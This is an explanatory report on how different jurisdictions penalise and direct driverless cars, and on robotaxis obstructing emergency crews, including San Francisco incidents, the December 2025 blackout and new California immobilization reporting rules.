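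Assistant Chief Travis Pickford of Austin ISD's police told The Texas Tribune (2026) in March that Waymo had received 25 of these tickets since August and had paid every one on time. Paying them did not stop the violations. In a letter of late November 2025, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, the district counted 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district.

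The tickets then became much less frequent. The total rose from 19 in late November to 25 in early March, or roughly one ticket every two and a half weeks. School holidays explain some of the drop, but Waymo also recalled its software over school buses in December. The recall is a more likely cause than the fines, which the company had been paying all along. The citations may have contributed indirectly by giving the district dated evidence of a pattern. NHTSA placed the district's letter in the file of its own investigation.

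### Other US states and proposals for a federal rule

Waymo also serves Atlanta and Miami, where the law is less specific about who gets the ticket. Georgia's traffic code defines "operator" to include any person who "causes a fully autonomous vehicle to move or travel" with the driving system engaged. A company that dispatches a robotaxi fits that description, but a passenger who taps "start ride" could arguably fit it too. An officer is unlikely to cite the passenger, but Arizona and Texas avoid the ambiguity by tying the citation to a filed document. Section 316.85 of Florida's statutes deems the engaged system to be the operator but does not name a person or company to receive the citation.

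Congress could override some of these state rules. Federal law already bars a state from setting a different standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal safety standard covers. The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House of Representatives passed in 2017, would also have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles, but the Senate never passed it. In early 2026, House members took up a new bill with the same name that would also override state rules on performance.

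The 2017 bill expressly let states keep their laws on traffic, law enforcement, registration and insurance, unless a law unreasonably restricted the vehicle's design or performance. Under wording like that, a Texas citation for running a red light would almost certainly still be valid. California's voice-link requirement, already open to legal challenge, would be at greater risk. The hardest case would be a permit restriction like the one on Waymo's freeway driving. A company could argue that the state was regulating how well its system performs, and the state could reply that it was keeping dangerous drivers off a road, as it does with human drivers. A single national standard would benefit a company whose cars run the same software everywhere, but it would take longer to change when police in one city discovered a new problem.

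### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Great Britain has written the most complete scheme, though most of it is not yet in force. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers for how the vehicle drives. A vehicle that can travel with no responsible person on board must also have a licensed operator to oversee it, as the law firm Shakespeare Martineau explains. One company could fill both roles, or a taxi firm could operate the cars while another company answers for how they drive.

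The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "user-in-charge" for a person who is in the driving position and can take control but is not driving. This person is immune from prosecution for offences that result from how the car drives itself. If the car speeds while the user-in-charge reads a book, for example, they are not guilty of speeding. They still count as the driver for other purposes, so they can be prosecuted for being drunk or unlicensed.

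The immunity ends if the car has asked her to take over and the time allowed has run out. It does not cover unpaid tolls, an illegally parked car she chooses to leave, or a system she has tampered with to make it work where it should not. In court, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time. An officer who stops a speeding car and is told "it was driving itself" therefore doesn't have to disprove that on the spot, but will need the vehicle's data later to know whom to pursue.

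When the car is at fault, the penalty comes from the Secretary of State, the minister responsible for transport, or from a traffic commissioner assigned the job. The civil sanctions in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* apply if an authorised vehicle "has committed a traffic infraction" while the company was responsible for it. A compliance notice requires the company to take steps, by a set date, to make similar infractions less likely across all its vehicles. A redress notice requires it to make up for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to road users. The minister can also impose a monetary penalty, up to a maximum that regulations may link to the company's turnover.

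Basing the maximum fine on turnover allows fines large enough to matter to a company with a large fleet. The compliance notice goes to the company that can alter the software, and a company that ignores it faces a further penalty. The entity escapes these sanctions if the licensed operator's breach of the rules that apply to it wholly caused the infraction, so the two companies could blame each other.

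Under section 57 of the Act, in *Part 3 Policing and investigation* (2024), anyone with power to direct a driver may give the same direction to a vehicle that appears to be driving itself, "by an appropriate communication with equipment of the vehicle". A communication is appropriate if the equipment "could reasonably be expected to receive and react to" it. Blue lights behind the car should qualify, and so should a raised hand if the car's cameras ought to recognise one. Britain gives officers this power expressly, whereas most jurisdictions extend a duty written for drivers to software.

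The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. Its provisions on passenger service permits came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*. These permits let companies run small taxi-like and bus-like pilots without a safety driver. The first will last about 12 to 18 months, though later ones can run for up to five years, as Digital Policy Alert reported when the government laid the permit rules before Parliament. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027, which is also the Department for Transport's target. Much still depends on secondary legislation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. The provisions on immunity and civil sanctions are among those not yet in force.

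### Germany, Japan and Shenzhen

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in July 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved operating areas. Each car must have a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can deactivate it during operation and approve manoeuvres but does not drive it. If a fallen tree blocks the lane and the car can only pass by crossing a solid line, it stops, proposes a route and waits for the supervisor's approval. The 2022 implementing regulation required supervisors to have an engineer's or technician's qualification, which is far stricter than California's rule that a remote assistant hold a driving licence.

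In Germany, the supervisor of a driverless car is not automatically fined when the car runs a red light, because German law generally fines people only for their own intentional or negligent conduct. The supervisor can be fined for neglecting a duty, such as failing to deactivate the car when it signals that this is necessary. The registered keeper has separate duties to maintain the car and ensure that someone supervises it. If a software error alone caused the violation, there may be nobody to fine. It is then up to the Federal Motor Transport Authority to act, since it grants the car's operating permit and can withdraw it.

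In Germany, police signals override traffic lights and signs, and a driverless car must be able to obey traffic rules by itself. If the car doesn't respond to an officer's signal, the officer can turn to its human supervisor, who can shut it down. The supervisor can also set a manoeuvre, but the law requires the car to check the manoeuvre first and stop safely instead if the manoeuvre would endanger people. This protects well against a supervisor's mistake, but it means the car may not move on an officer's order even when the supervisor tries to carry it out.

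Japan has allowed driverless services since 1 April 2023, under a permit system in its revised Road Traffic Act. To apply, a company submits a plan of where and how its cars will run to the prefecture's public safety commission, the civilian body that oversees the local police. The company must appoint a supervisor, who may be on board or watch remotely by video and audio. When a car's automated operation has ended and police give an instruction at the scene, the supervisor must take immediate steps to comply. After a crash, the company must send someone to the scene.

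Penalties for bad driving fall on the permit holder. The commission can order it to make changes, suspend its permit for up to six months or revoke it. In serious cases the chief of the local police station can suspend the permit provisionally for up to 30 days. That power is unusual, because it lets the police stop a service before a regulator elsewhere would have studied the case. Japan's first permitted service, a few slow electric carts on a path in the town of Eiheiji, halted for more than four months after one cart touched an unattended bicycle in October 2023. A rule that readily leads to such a long halt probably works best with small operations, and would be much harder to apply to a fleet of a thousand taxis.

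In China, cities have written many of the detailed rules on driverless cars. Shenzhen's regulations on intelligent connected vehicles, in force since August 2022, let fully autonomous cars run without a driver only in areas and on roads that the traffic police have designated. If a car breaks traffic law while nobody is driving, the traffic police give its owner or manager the ordinary fine but no licence penalty points.

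This takes little adaptation, because Chinese traffic police already rely heavily on cameras. National law lets them penalise a vehicle's owner or manager on the basis of a camera record, so they can handle a robotaxi's red-light violation in the same way as anyone else's, without a signature or a roadside conversation. However, the penalty is weaker because it no longer includes points. National law caps the fine for an ordinary violation of this kind at 200 yuan, less than $30, and for a human driver the six points for running a red light matter far more than the money.

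In December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport issued guidelines that let driverless taxis use remote safety operators if the city government agrees, with at least one operator for every three cars. With this ratio, a police officer is more likely to reach someone who is free to help than if a small team supported a large fleet. The ratio is also expensive to meet, so companies have an interest in getting it relaxed.

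### What each design gives an officer

| Jurisdiction | Who receives the penalty | What it is | Who must be reachable | What an officer may order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Whoever filed the statement with the state | Ordinary citation | The company, through its police plan | What traffic law lets police order a driver to do |
| Texas | Authorisation holder, or the owner of a private car | Ordinary citation; restriction or suspension only for serious danger | A fleet support specialist, for commercial cars | As in Arizona |
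| Georgia | The person who causes the car to move | Ordinary citation | The owner or operator, after a crash | As in Arizona |
| Great Britain, once fully in force | The self-driving entity | Compliance notice, redress notice or monetary penalty | The licensed operator, if the car has no user-in-charge | Anything a driver could be told, through the car's equipment |
| Germany | The supervisor or keeper, for neglecting a duty | Administrative fine; loss of the operating permit | The technical supervisor | Police signals bind the car; the supervisor can deactivate it |
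| Japan | The permit holder | Order to make changes, suspension or revocation | The supervisor, on board or remote | Instructions at the scene, which the supervisor must act on |
| Shenzhen | The owner or manager | Ordinary fine without points | A remote safety operator, where the car uses one | Police directions, which override signals |

The British and Japanese rules are the most useful to an officer who needs a car to do something immediately. The British rule gives legal force to a signal that the car itself should recognise. The Japanese rule puts a duty on a named supervisor, which helps more once the car has failed to recognise a signal, so the two would work well together. In Arizona and Texas, an officer's power to give orders comes from general traffic law, and the new statutes mainly add a company contact.

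On paper, Arizona and Texas give patrol officers the most power to seek penalties, because an officer can start a case against the company without waiting for a regulator. But that power does little if each citation requires an affidavit, a supervisor and a court summons, as the handful issued in Austin shows. A small administrative change would help. Texas already requires companies to register their contact details, so it could let officers send citations electronically to that address and treat them as delivered. Sending a copy to the motor vehicle department would also show the state when one company's cars kept making the same mistake, even if no single instance was seriously dangerous.

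British and German officers will have no comparable ticket for a driverless car's own mistake. They can report what they saw, but a minister or an authority decides whether to act. This division of labour is reasonable for software faults, which a patrol officer can neither diagnose nor correct, but it works only if the reports arrive and somebody reads them. Britain's sanctions require no minimum number of infractions and no proof of serious danger, so a single well-documented report from a constable could lead to an order covering an entire fleet if the minister acts on it.

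## Driverless cars at emergency scenes

A driverless car can do harm at a fire or a shooting just by stopping where crews need to work, even if it commits no obvious traffic offence. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) told driverless car developers in a letter that it had identified "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones.

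The incidents fall into four groups, which put different demands on the car.

| What the car does | Example | Effect on the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in the path of an emergency vehicle | A Waymo in front of an ambulance in Austin in 2026 | Lost time or a longer route |
| Drives into a taped or hosed area | Cars that dragged power lines and barrier tape along a San Francisco street in 2023 | Danger to people on foot, and damage to equipment |
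| Stands at a fire station or beside an ambulance | Cars blocking stations, as city officials reported in 2026 | An engine cannot leave, or a stretcher cannot get through |
| Freezes at the same time as many others | The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 | No clear street to use instead, and a queue for the company's help |

No single default response suits all four. A car in front of an ambulance should usually move, but a car about to cross a fire hose should stop, because driving over the hose may damage it or cut off water to firefighters inside a building.

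### How a safe stop becomes a hazard

When a robotaxi's software cannot determine how to proceed, the car may stop to avoid a crash, which can obstruct an emergency crew. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the car industry's definitions of safety do not easily cover the harm this causes.

ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as the probability of physical injury combined with its severity. The standard concerns harm caused by malfunctions. If a robotaxi cannot interpret its surroundings reliably and stops outside a fire station, it has hit nobody and has done what its designers intended. An engineer could apply these definitions and find no hazard, even though the stopped car puts a patient a mile away at risk by delaying the fire engine.

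A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. These hazards are caused by "functional insufficiencies", which can be gaps in the requirements or limits in the technology. But Koopman and Widen observe that this standard, too, is largely based on the assumption that losses come from crashes. A third standard, UL 4600, covers a wider range of losses, but the developer defines what "safe" means in its own safety case for the vehicle.

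NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, used the same term in the agency's letter. He wrote that the inability to detect and respond to an emergency scene is a functional insufficiency and that such scenes are not rare "edge cases". The term implies that obstruction is a shortcoming of the driving system, even when the system works as designed. NHTSA can order recalls for defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety, and the letter seems to be a step toward treating obstruction as such a defect.

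An emergency can also fill a street with smoke and hoses within minutes, putting a robotaxi that was driving correctly outside its operational design domain. Koopman and Widen argue that a developer must plan for a car that is forced out of its domain at short notice, as well as keep the car from entering unsuitable places. A robotaxi already halfway down the street might have to reverse out slowly or pull into a driveway, both of which are harder than stopping.

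The car also lacks information about the harm that stopping could cause. A human driver with an ambulance behind her doesn't know how ill the patient is either, but she assumes the call is urgent and will mount a kerb if she has to. Software that accounts only for collision risk will tend to keep the car still, even if each minute of delay could matter more than a scraped wheel.

### San Francisco's record in 2022 and 2023

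San Francisco collected the first large set of these incidents. Fire crews reported encounters with driverless cars at calls on the department's form for unusual occurrences. The city also drew on 911 calls, staff reports, news stories and social media. By August 2023 emergency responders had reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's total later reached 74, according to Koopman and Widen. Eleven of the 74 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with some of the most frequent emergency calls in the country.

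Most of the early incidents involved Cruise. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, told the state's Public Utilities Commission that its record of Waymo incidents had been "quite limited" in January 2023, but that this had changed during the year.

One of the best-known cases happened on the night of 21 January 2023. According to the city's account to the commission, a Cruise car entered a street where firefighters were fighting a fire and approached the hoses on the ground. The firefighters could not stop it until they smashed one of its front windows. There was no driver to hear them shout, and they had no control that would stop the car.

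A Cruise car and a fire engine collided in the Tenderloin on 17 August 2023, injuring the car's passenger. The car had entered the junction on a green light while the engine was crossing on red with its siren and lights on. Traffic law required the car to yield. Cruise said at the time that its car had detected the siren, but that the engine's path was hard to predict because it was travelling in the oncoming lane. Fire engines often use the oncoming lane to get past a queue, so the software needed to handle this situation.

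Accounts conflict over an incident three days earlier, south of Market Street. According to a fire department report, two Cruise cars were standing in the right-hand lanes of a four-lane, one-way street where a vehicle had hit a pedestrian. The department wrote that the cars delayed the ambulance, which could not leave until a police vehicle in another lane moved. The patient died soon after reaching hospital.

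Cruise denied that its cars had caused any delay. Citing video from the cars, it said one left when the light turned green and the other stayed in its lane to yield to the people directing traffic. It also said that other vehicles, including another ambulance, passed the second car on the right, and that the patient's ambulance left as soon as the crew had loaded her.

In both accounts, one car stood still near the ambulance for some time, but they differ on whether the ambulance could have left through the space beside it. A gap that looks wide enough on video may be too tight for a crew in a hurry, but the crew may also have blamed the robotaxi for a delay that the crowded street caused. Neither account shows that the patient would have lived without the delay. Koopman and Widen found no incident in the San Francisco reports that had definitely harmed anyone, though they point out that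 each one drew attention away from an emergency.

The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a set of slides for a meeting with CPUC, says "SF doesn't know" how many unexpected stops occurred. Operators did not disclose the number. CPUC required data on collisions, citations and drop-offs too far from the kerb, but acknowledged that neither of its programmes required detailed reports of stops without a collision. After CPUC approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023, the city asked it to reconsider, partly because SFMTA wanted Waymo to report incidents of street interference.

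### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise lost its driverless permits over a crash that developed in a somewhat similar way to the obstructions. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian, then braked hard and stopped. Its software lost track of her and pulled the car over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath. Moving out of a traffic lane is normally sensible after a minor collision, but the software began the manoeuvre without establishing where the injured person was.

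California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing later that month, after claims that the company had cut short its video of the crash. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a human driver in the state. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024 and confirmed in February 2025 that the passenger service would not return, according to California State Assembly staff. Waymo then accounted for most of San Francisco's driverless traffic, so a fault in its system could affect the whole city at once.

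### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E contributed to a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, where many traffic lights were dark.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. It is difficult to tell whether the light is off, rather than hidden or badly lit, and whether other drivers will also take turns. When the software could not determine this confidently, it sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that the car could proceed, and the car waited for the answer. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment.

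The number of assistants needed is roughly the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each request takes. In a power cut, hundreds of cars have the same problem at once, so requests jump while the number of assistants stays the same. Each unanswered request also leaves a car stopped at a junction, which slows the traffic around it and may trap other Waymos.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the Public Utilities Commission. The first lights failed at about noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began to call some cars back because its depots had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and waiting times lengthened. Waymo suspended its passenger service at about 5.55 p.m. and told cars to park or return to the depot. Service resumed the next day, except in areas still without power.

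The cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, unable to proceed without outside help. There were about half as many cars as stops, and a spokesperson told The Voice, a San Francisco publication, that some had stopped more than once. Some later accounts wrongly reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

Waymo stresses that over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff, tow trucks or first responders had to collect the rest, which the company put at about 60 cars, including some parked out of the way of traffic. It adds that some stops were caused by congestion and other drivers' behaviour rather than dark lights. These qualifications are fair, but the cars crossed about 7,000 dark lights that day, so there was roughly one long stop for every four or five crossings. The 96 per cent figure also doesn't show how long cars blocked junctions before driving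 on, which the company declined to disclose at a city hearing in March.

The published figures do not fully explain the backlog either. If the cars had made all 7,000 crossings evenly between noon and 6 p.m., they would have made about 20 a minute. Even if each crossing had needed a minute of an assistant's time, 20 people could have kept up. Waymo told the March hearing that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. Either the requests came much closer together, or they took far longer than a minute each, or few of the operators were free.

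The telephone line for first responders was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

### What the stopped cars did to emergency crews

The county transportation authority, SFCTA, gives the most specific account of the harm. It reports that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. First responders moved at least two cars themselves.

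This account took time to emerge. Soon after the blackout, a San Francisco Standard article reposted by Lightsource attributed the claim about the two fires to Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, and a fire department spokesperson could not confirm it at the time. Waymo told the commission that it could not speculate about first responders' experience. The 40-minute figure would be easier to interpret if the ambulance's route and the other traffic on it were known, because the blackout had jammed many streets before any Waymo stopped there. Even so, 40 minutes is a very long delay, and there may have been more cases that evening than the three known ones.

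Waymo was also slow to release its own count of stalled robotaxis. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported in early January that the company was withholding it. According to The Voice, Waymo claimed at a hearing that month that the data were confidential, and a judge reprimanded it for doing so. Waymo disclosed the total on 30 January but said it was not giving up its claim to keep such data secret in future.

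### Waymo's fix

Waymo's main remedy is that staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which makes cars there more likely to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop without sending a request to staff. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark lights suddenly increase, so they can act before a queue builds up. At the March hearing, the company described more training for the people who answer its emergency line and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

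The regional marker addresses the direct cause and should make a repeat much less likely. However, cars that request help less often will occasionally misjudge a junction while no remote assistant is looking at the camera images. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile, since the cars had crossed thousands of dark junctions successfully, but the benefit depends on someone marking the right area promptly.

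An earthquake would be a harder test, because it could cut power, overload mobile networks and block streets with rubble all at once. In 2024, after a concert overloaded the mobile network and stranded a group of robotaxis, Koopman and Widen asked what would happen if a natural disaster cut communications or put traffic lights out of action. After the blackout, Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now require proof that companies can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). But Waymo told the commission in its filing that the blackout raised no safety issue that the commission's current rule-making needed to address.

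KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the hearing did not reassure San Francisco's supervisors, the members of its legislature. Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on assistants as far away as the Philippines in a local emergency. Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, replied that their location had made no difference. He was probably right about that evening, when there were too few people to answer, wherever they were. Supervisor Myrna Melgar's criticism was harder to answer. She thought Waymo's support was adequate from day to day but not for a disaster, and the company would not say how many extra staff it had hired.

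### Obstructions in 2026

Emergency officials also reported problems when there was no power outage. Patrick Rabbitt, the San Francisco fire department's deputy chief of operations, told the March hearing that crews could not always reach Waymo by telephone. Sometimes they reached a remote operator who couldn't move the car, so firefighters had to move it themselves. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, objected to first responders becoming "default roadside assistance". Her department also answers 911 calls, and she warned that too many calls about stuck cars could delay help for someone whose life was in danger.

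The day before that hearing, a Waymo had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Captain Christa Stedman, spokesperson for the city's emergency medical service, told The Texas Tribune that crews trained for this and had resolved it quickly "without a significant impact to patient care". Her account suggests that the good outcome depended partly on the crew having learned how to deal with the car.

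Dallas had less time to prepare. In March, its officials were still working out procedures for driverless vehicles, according to The Texas Tribune. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes body-camera video, released in June, of the response to a natural gas explosion that killed people at an apartment building. An empty Waymo was blocking emergency crews, and a Dallas County deputy constable had to drive it away. The deputy could not have done this with a Zoox robotaxi or a Tesla Cybercab.

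Officials from San Francisco and Austin also complained to NHTSA at a private meeting in March, and reporters obtained a recording. WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* quotes a fire official who called the cars "a safety issue for our crews as well as the victims". Carroll told the regulators that she was seeing "backsliding of some things that had improved". The officials described cars that froze, blocked stations and ignored hand signals, according to AI Directory. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* reports that officials thought Waymo's own response during emergencies had also deteriorated.

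The complaint is more credible because these officials deal with the cars every week and had earlier credited Waymo with improvements. But Waymo's Bay Area fleet grew by about half in the year to August 2026, so crews would have met more stuck cars even if the cars had not become worse. Carroll's remark about faults returning after a fix is stronger evidence that they had, since a larger fleet would not by itself bring back a fault that had gone. A software update meant to improve one kind of driving can make another worse, but only the company's test records would show whether this had happened.

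Stalled driverless cars can lead to 911 calls even when there was no emergency to begin with. In May a woman filmed herself behind two Waymos that stayed at a junction through ten green lights. She waited for about 50 minutes and then called 911, according to Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move*. Her call gave a dispatcher the kind of extra work that Carroll feared.

People disagree about who should pay for that work. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles. It calls for emergency plans, made with local officials, that allow for lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and cars blocking the road. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency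 response* (2026) reported that a San Francisco supervisor proposed in July 2026 to fine companies whose cars interfere with emergency operations. The state holds most of the power to regulate the cars, so a city fine might face a legal challenge.

In its letter, NHTSA gave companies until the end of July to start presenting solutions at meetings with the agency. Morrison noted that human drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail. But it was unclear how the agency would punish a company for the same conduct, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

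### How often it happens

Calculating an incident rate requires the number of incidents and the miles driven, and both are uncertain. The fire department's 74 reports are the best count available for any city. Cruise announced in autumn 2023 that it had driven 5 million driverless miles, most of them in San Francisco, and Waymo's researchers counted about 1.8 million there up to October. The combined total is roughly 6.5 million miles.

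The rate of incidents per million miles is *n* / (*s* × *m*), where *n* is the number of reports, *s* is the share of incidents that crews report, and *m* is the number of miles driven, in millions. The rate depends heavily on *s*, which is unknown.

| Share of incidents reported | Estimated incidents | Per million miles | Miles per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74 | 11 | 88,000 |
| 50% | 148 | 23 | 44,000 |
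| 25% | 296 | 46 | 22,000 |
| 10% | 740 | 114 | 8,800 |

An error in the mileage would matter less than under-reporting. Every rate would be 30 per cent higher if the mileage were 5 million rather than 6.5 million, but ten times higher if only one in ten incidents were reported.

The blackout gives some idea of how much goes unreported. Callers made 20 complaints about Waymos to the city's 311 information line that evening, or one for every 80 long stops. The 31 calls from dispatchers were one for every 51. Fire crews presumably report a much larger share of the cars that get in their way, because the delay happens to them and their department asked for the forms. But a crew that loses 20 seconds on a busy night may not report it. San Francisco's transportation authority warned in January 2023 that reported stops were likely a fraction of the total. Most reports were of stops late at night,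 when few people were about, and many witnesses would not think of calling 911.

Miles driven are also a poor measure of how often robotaxis encounter emergencies, since a car can drive for days without passing one. Obstructions per encounter with an emergency vehicle or scene would be a more useful rate. There may be 11 reports from the area around the Tenderloin only because cars there meet more fire engines. Nobody has published the number of encounters, although the companies could probably estimate it from their cars' recordings.

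There is no comparable figure for human drivers, who also block ambulances, drive over hoses and panic at sirens. The fire department's 74 reports therefore show that robotaxis caused a problem, but not whether they caused more of it per mile than other cars.

Even a low incident rate matters because robotaxis drive so many miles. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to California State Assembly staff. At 11 incidents per million miles, the average robotaxi rate in 2023, Waymo would have had about 700 incidents. At a tenth of that rate, it would still have had about 70.

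### Why crash statistics do not settle the question

Waymo responds to criticism of how its cars behave at emergencies partly by citing their crash record. It told KQED that in San Francisco its cars had 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that treats the safety benefit as plausible but also reports disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

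Both records can be accurate, because crash statistics leave out harm that involves no collision. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and the patient dies, the statistics don't include that death. The benefit also goes mainly to people in and around the car, while any harm from an obstruction falls on someone elsewhere who called for help.

Timing is another difference. Ordinary crashes are spread over the year, but a failure that affects many cars at once, such as the blackout, stops hundreds of them within an hour, when crews already have more calls than they can handle. An annual average does not show this clustering. Koopman and Widen argue more generally that having fewer crashes than human drivers cannot be the only test of acceptable safety, because a company could pass it while creating risks for people who had not been at risk before.

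Calculating the net effect of fewer crashes and obstructed emergency crews would require the length of each delay, the condition of each patient and the medical effect of the delay, and the public record has almost none of this. The reduction in crashes is large enough that it may well save more lives than are lost to obstructions. But a company can both avoid crashes and keep its cars out of the way of ambulances, so a good crash record does not excuse obstructing them.

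### The new immobilization reports

California has started to collect better data. Under rules from April 2026, companies with a deployment permit must send the DMV a list of vehicle immobilizations every quarter, and companies testing without a driver must send one every month. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for the first quarterly reports. The next are due on 31 December. As of early December, no figures from these reports appear to be public.

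California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* asks for the time and location of each stop, the speed limit, how many minutes passed before a human drove the car, what staff tried first and who finally moved it. Separate codes record whether the car was:

- blocking an active emergency vehicle or a police or fire station;
- stopped on rail tracks;
- interfering with the scene of an active emergency;
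- within 50 metres of another immobilised car from the same manufacturer.

Dividing the number of stops that blocked emergency crews by the companies' quarterly mileage would give a rate that does not depend on firefighters filling in forms. A rise in that rate after a software update would support Carroll's complaint about backsliding.

These reports will leave out many stops, however, because a stop that ends after advice from a remote assistant does not seem to count as an immobilization. The Public Utilities Commission, by contrast, counts "stoppage events", which are stops of two minutes or more where the car needs outside help, including advice from a remote assistant. The two counts can differ widely, as they did during the blackout.

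| Measure | What counts | Blackout total |
|---|---|---|
| Stoppage event | A stop of at least two minutes in which the car needs outside help | 1,593 |
| Vehicle immobilization | A stop in a travel lane that ends with retrieval or a human driving | About 60 at most |
| Known obstruction of emergency services | A case that the city identified | At least 3 |

An immobilization report would therefore have left out nearly all of the blackout stops, including that of a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove on after an assistant replied. The template lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as one way a stop can end, although the regulation's definition seems to exclude such cases. Two companies could read the rules differently and report very different totals for the same behaviour. The DMV could prevent that by requiring companies to report every stop over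 two minutes that blocks a travel lane, however it ends.

A robotaxi that drives through barrier tape and between firefighters without stopping is not included in either official count, because it has caused neither a stoppage event nor an immobilization. Unless it hits something, the state will learn of it only if an officer sends a notice of noncompliance or somebody complains.

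## Moving a stopped car and keeping cars out of an area

An officer who finds a driverless car blocking a road has up to five ways to clear it, listed here in the order officers would normally try them.

| Method | What it needs | Time on record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff reroute the car | A data connection and a working driving system | 30 seconds to reach staff under California's rules; 53 minutes in the worst known case | The system rejects the suggestion, or staff misjudge the scene |
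| A remote driver moves it | A fast, steady connection and a company that offers remote driving | No reliable figure | The connection lags or drops |
| An officer drives it | Manual controls, an unlocked car and the company's authorisation | About a minute and a half in Austin | Nobody answers, or the identity check drags on |
| The company's crew collects it | Staff close enough to come | No reliable figure | Traffic, or more stopped cars than crews |
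| A tow truck removes it | A truck and a way to free the wheels | No reliable figure | The truck gets stuck in the same queue |

### Help from a distance

Reaching the remote staff does not guarantee that the car will move. According to Waymo (2024), its driving system may still stop the car after staff suggest a path, if stopping appears safest. Staff also make mistakes. In January 2026 a Waymo in Austin illegally passed a school bus because a remote assistant had wrongly told it that it could, according to a preliminary finding by federal accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board, reported by The Texas Tribune.

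WIRED reported that Nicole Jones, an assistant chief of the San Francisco police, told federal regulators that officers were frustrated at having to put their heads inside driverless cars to speak to remote operators.

A remote driver could back a stopped car out of the way. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, counted at least seven developers that could operate their cars remotely in some way, but the count may include systems in which the operator only picks a path for the car to follow.

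California will tighten its rules on remote support for driverless cars in July 2028, under a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies will need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they may have to run at once, and remote drivers will have to be in the United States.

An earlier version of the bill also required one remote worker for every five passenger cars. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) compares that ratio with Waymo's, which is about one assistant for every 43 cars. It cites research by Bogg and Birrell, which found that one person can most effectively supervise five to seven cars. But the people in that research monitored cars continuously, whereas Waymo's assistants answer requests, so the research is a poor guide to how many assistants Waymo needs.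 The digest of the signed law does not mention a ratio.

### An officer at the wheel in Nashville

At about 9 p.m. on Friday 10 April 2026, a Waymo stopped in a crosswalk at an intersection in downtown Nashville. *Watch Tenn. Police Officer Move Self‑Driving Waymo Vehicle Blocking Traffic* (Vince, 2026) describes body-camera video of officers trying to get into the car while crowds walked past. After a window came down, an officer got inside and spoke to a Waymo representative, who verified the officer's identity. The officer then drove the car out of the intersection. Nashville police had moved another Waymo in a similar way the month before.

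The identity check is a reasonable precaution, because without it anyone who reached through an open window could drive off in the car. It also means an overloaded support line can delay an officer already in the driver's seat.

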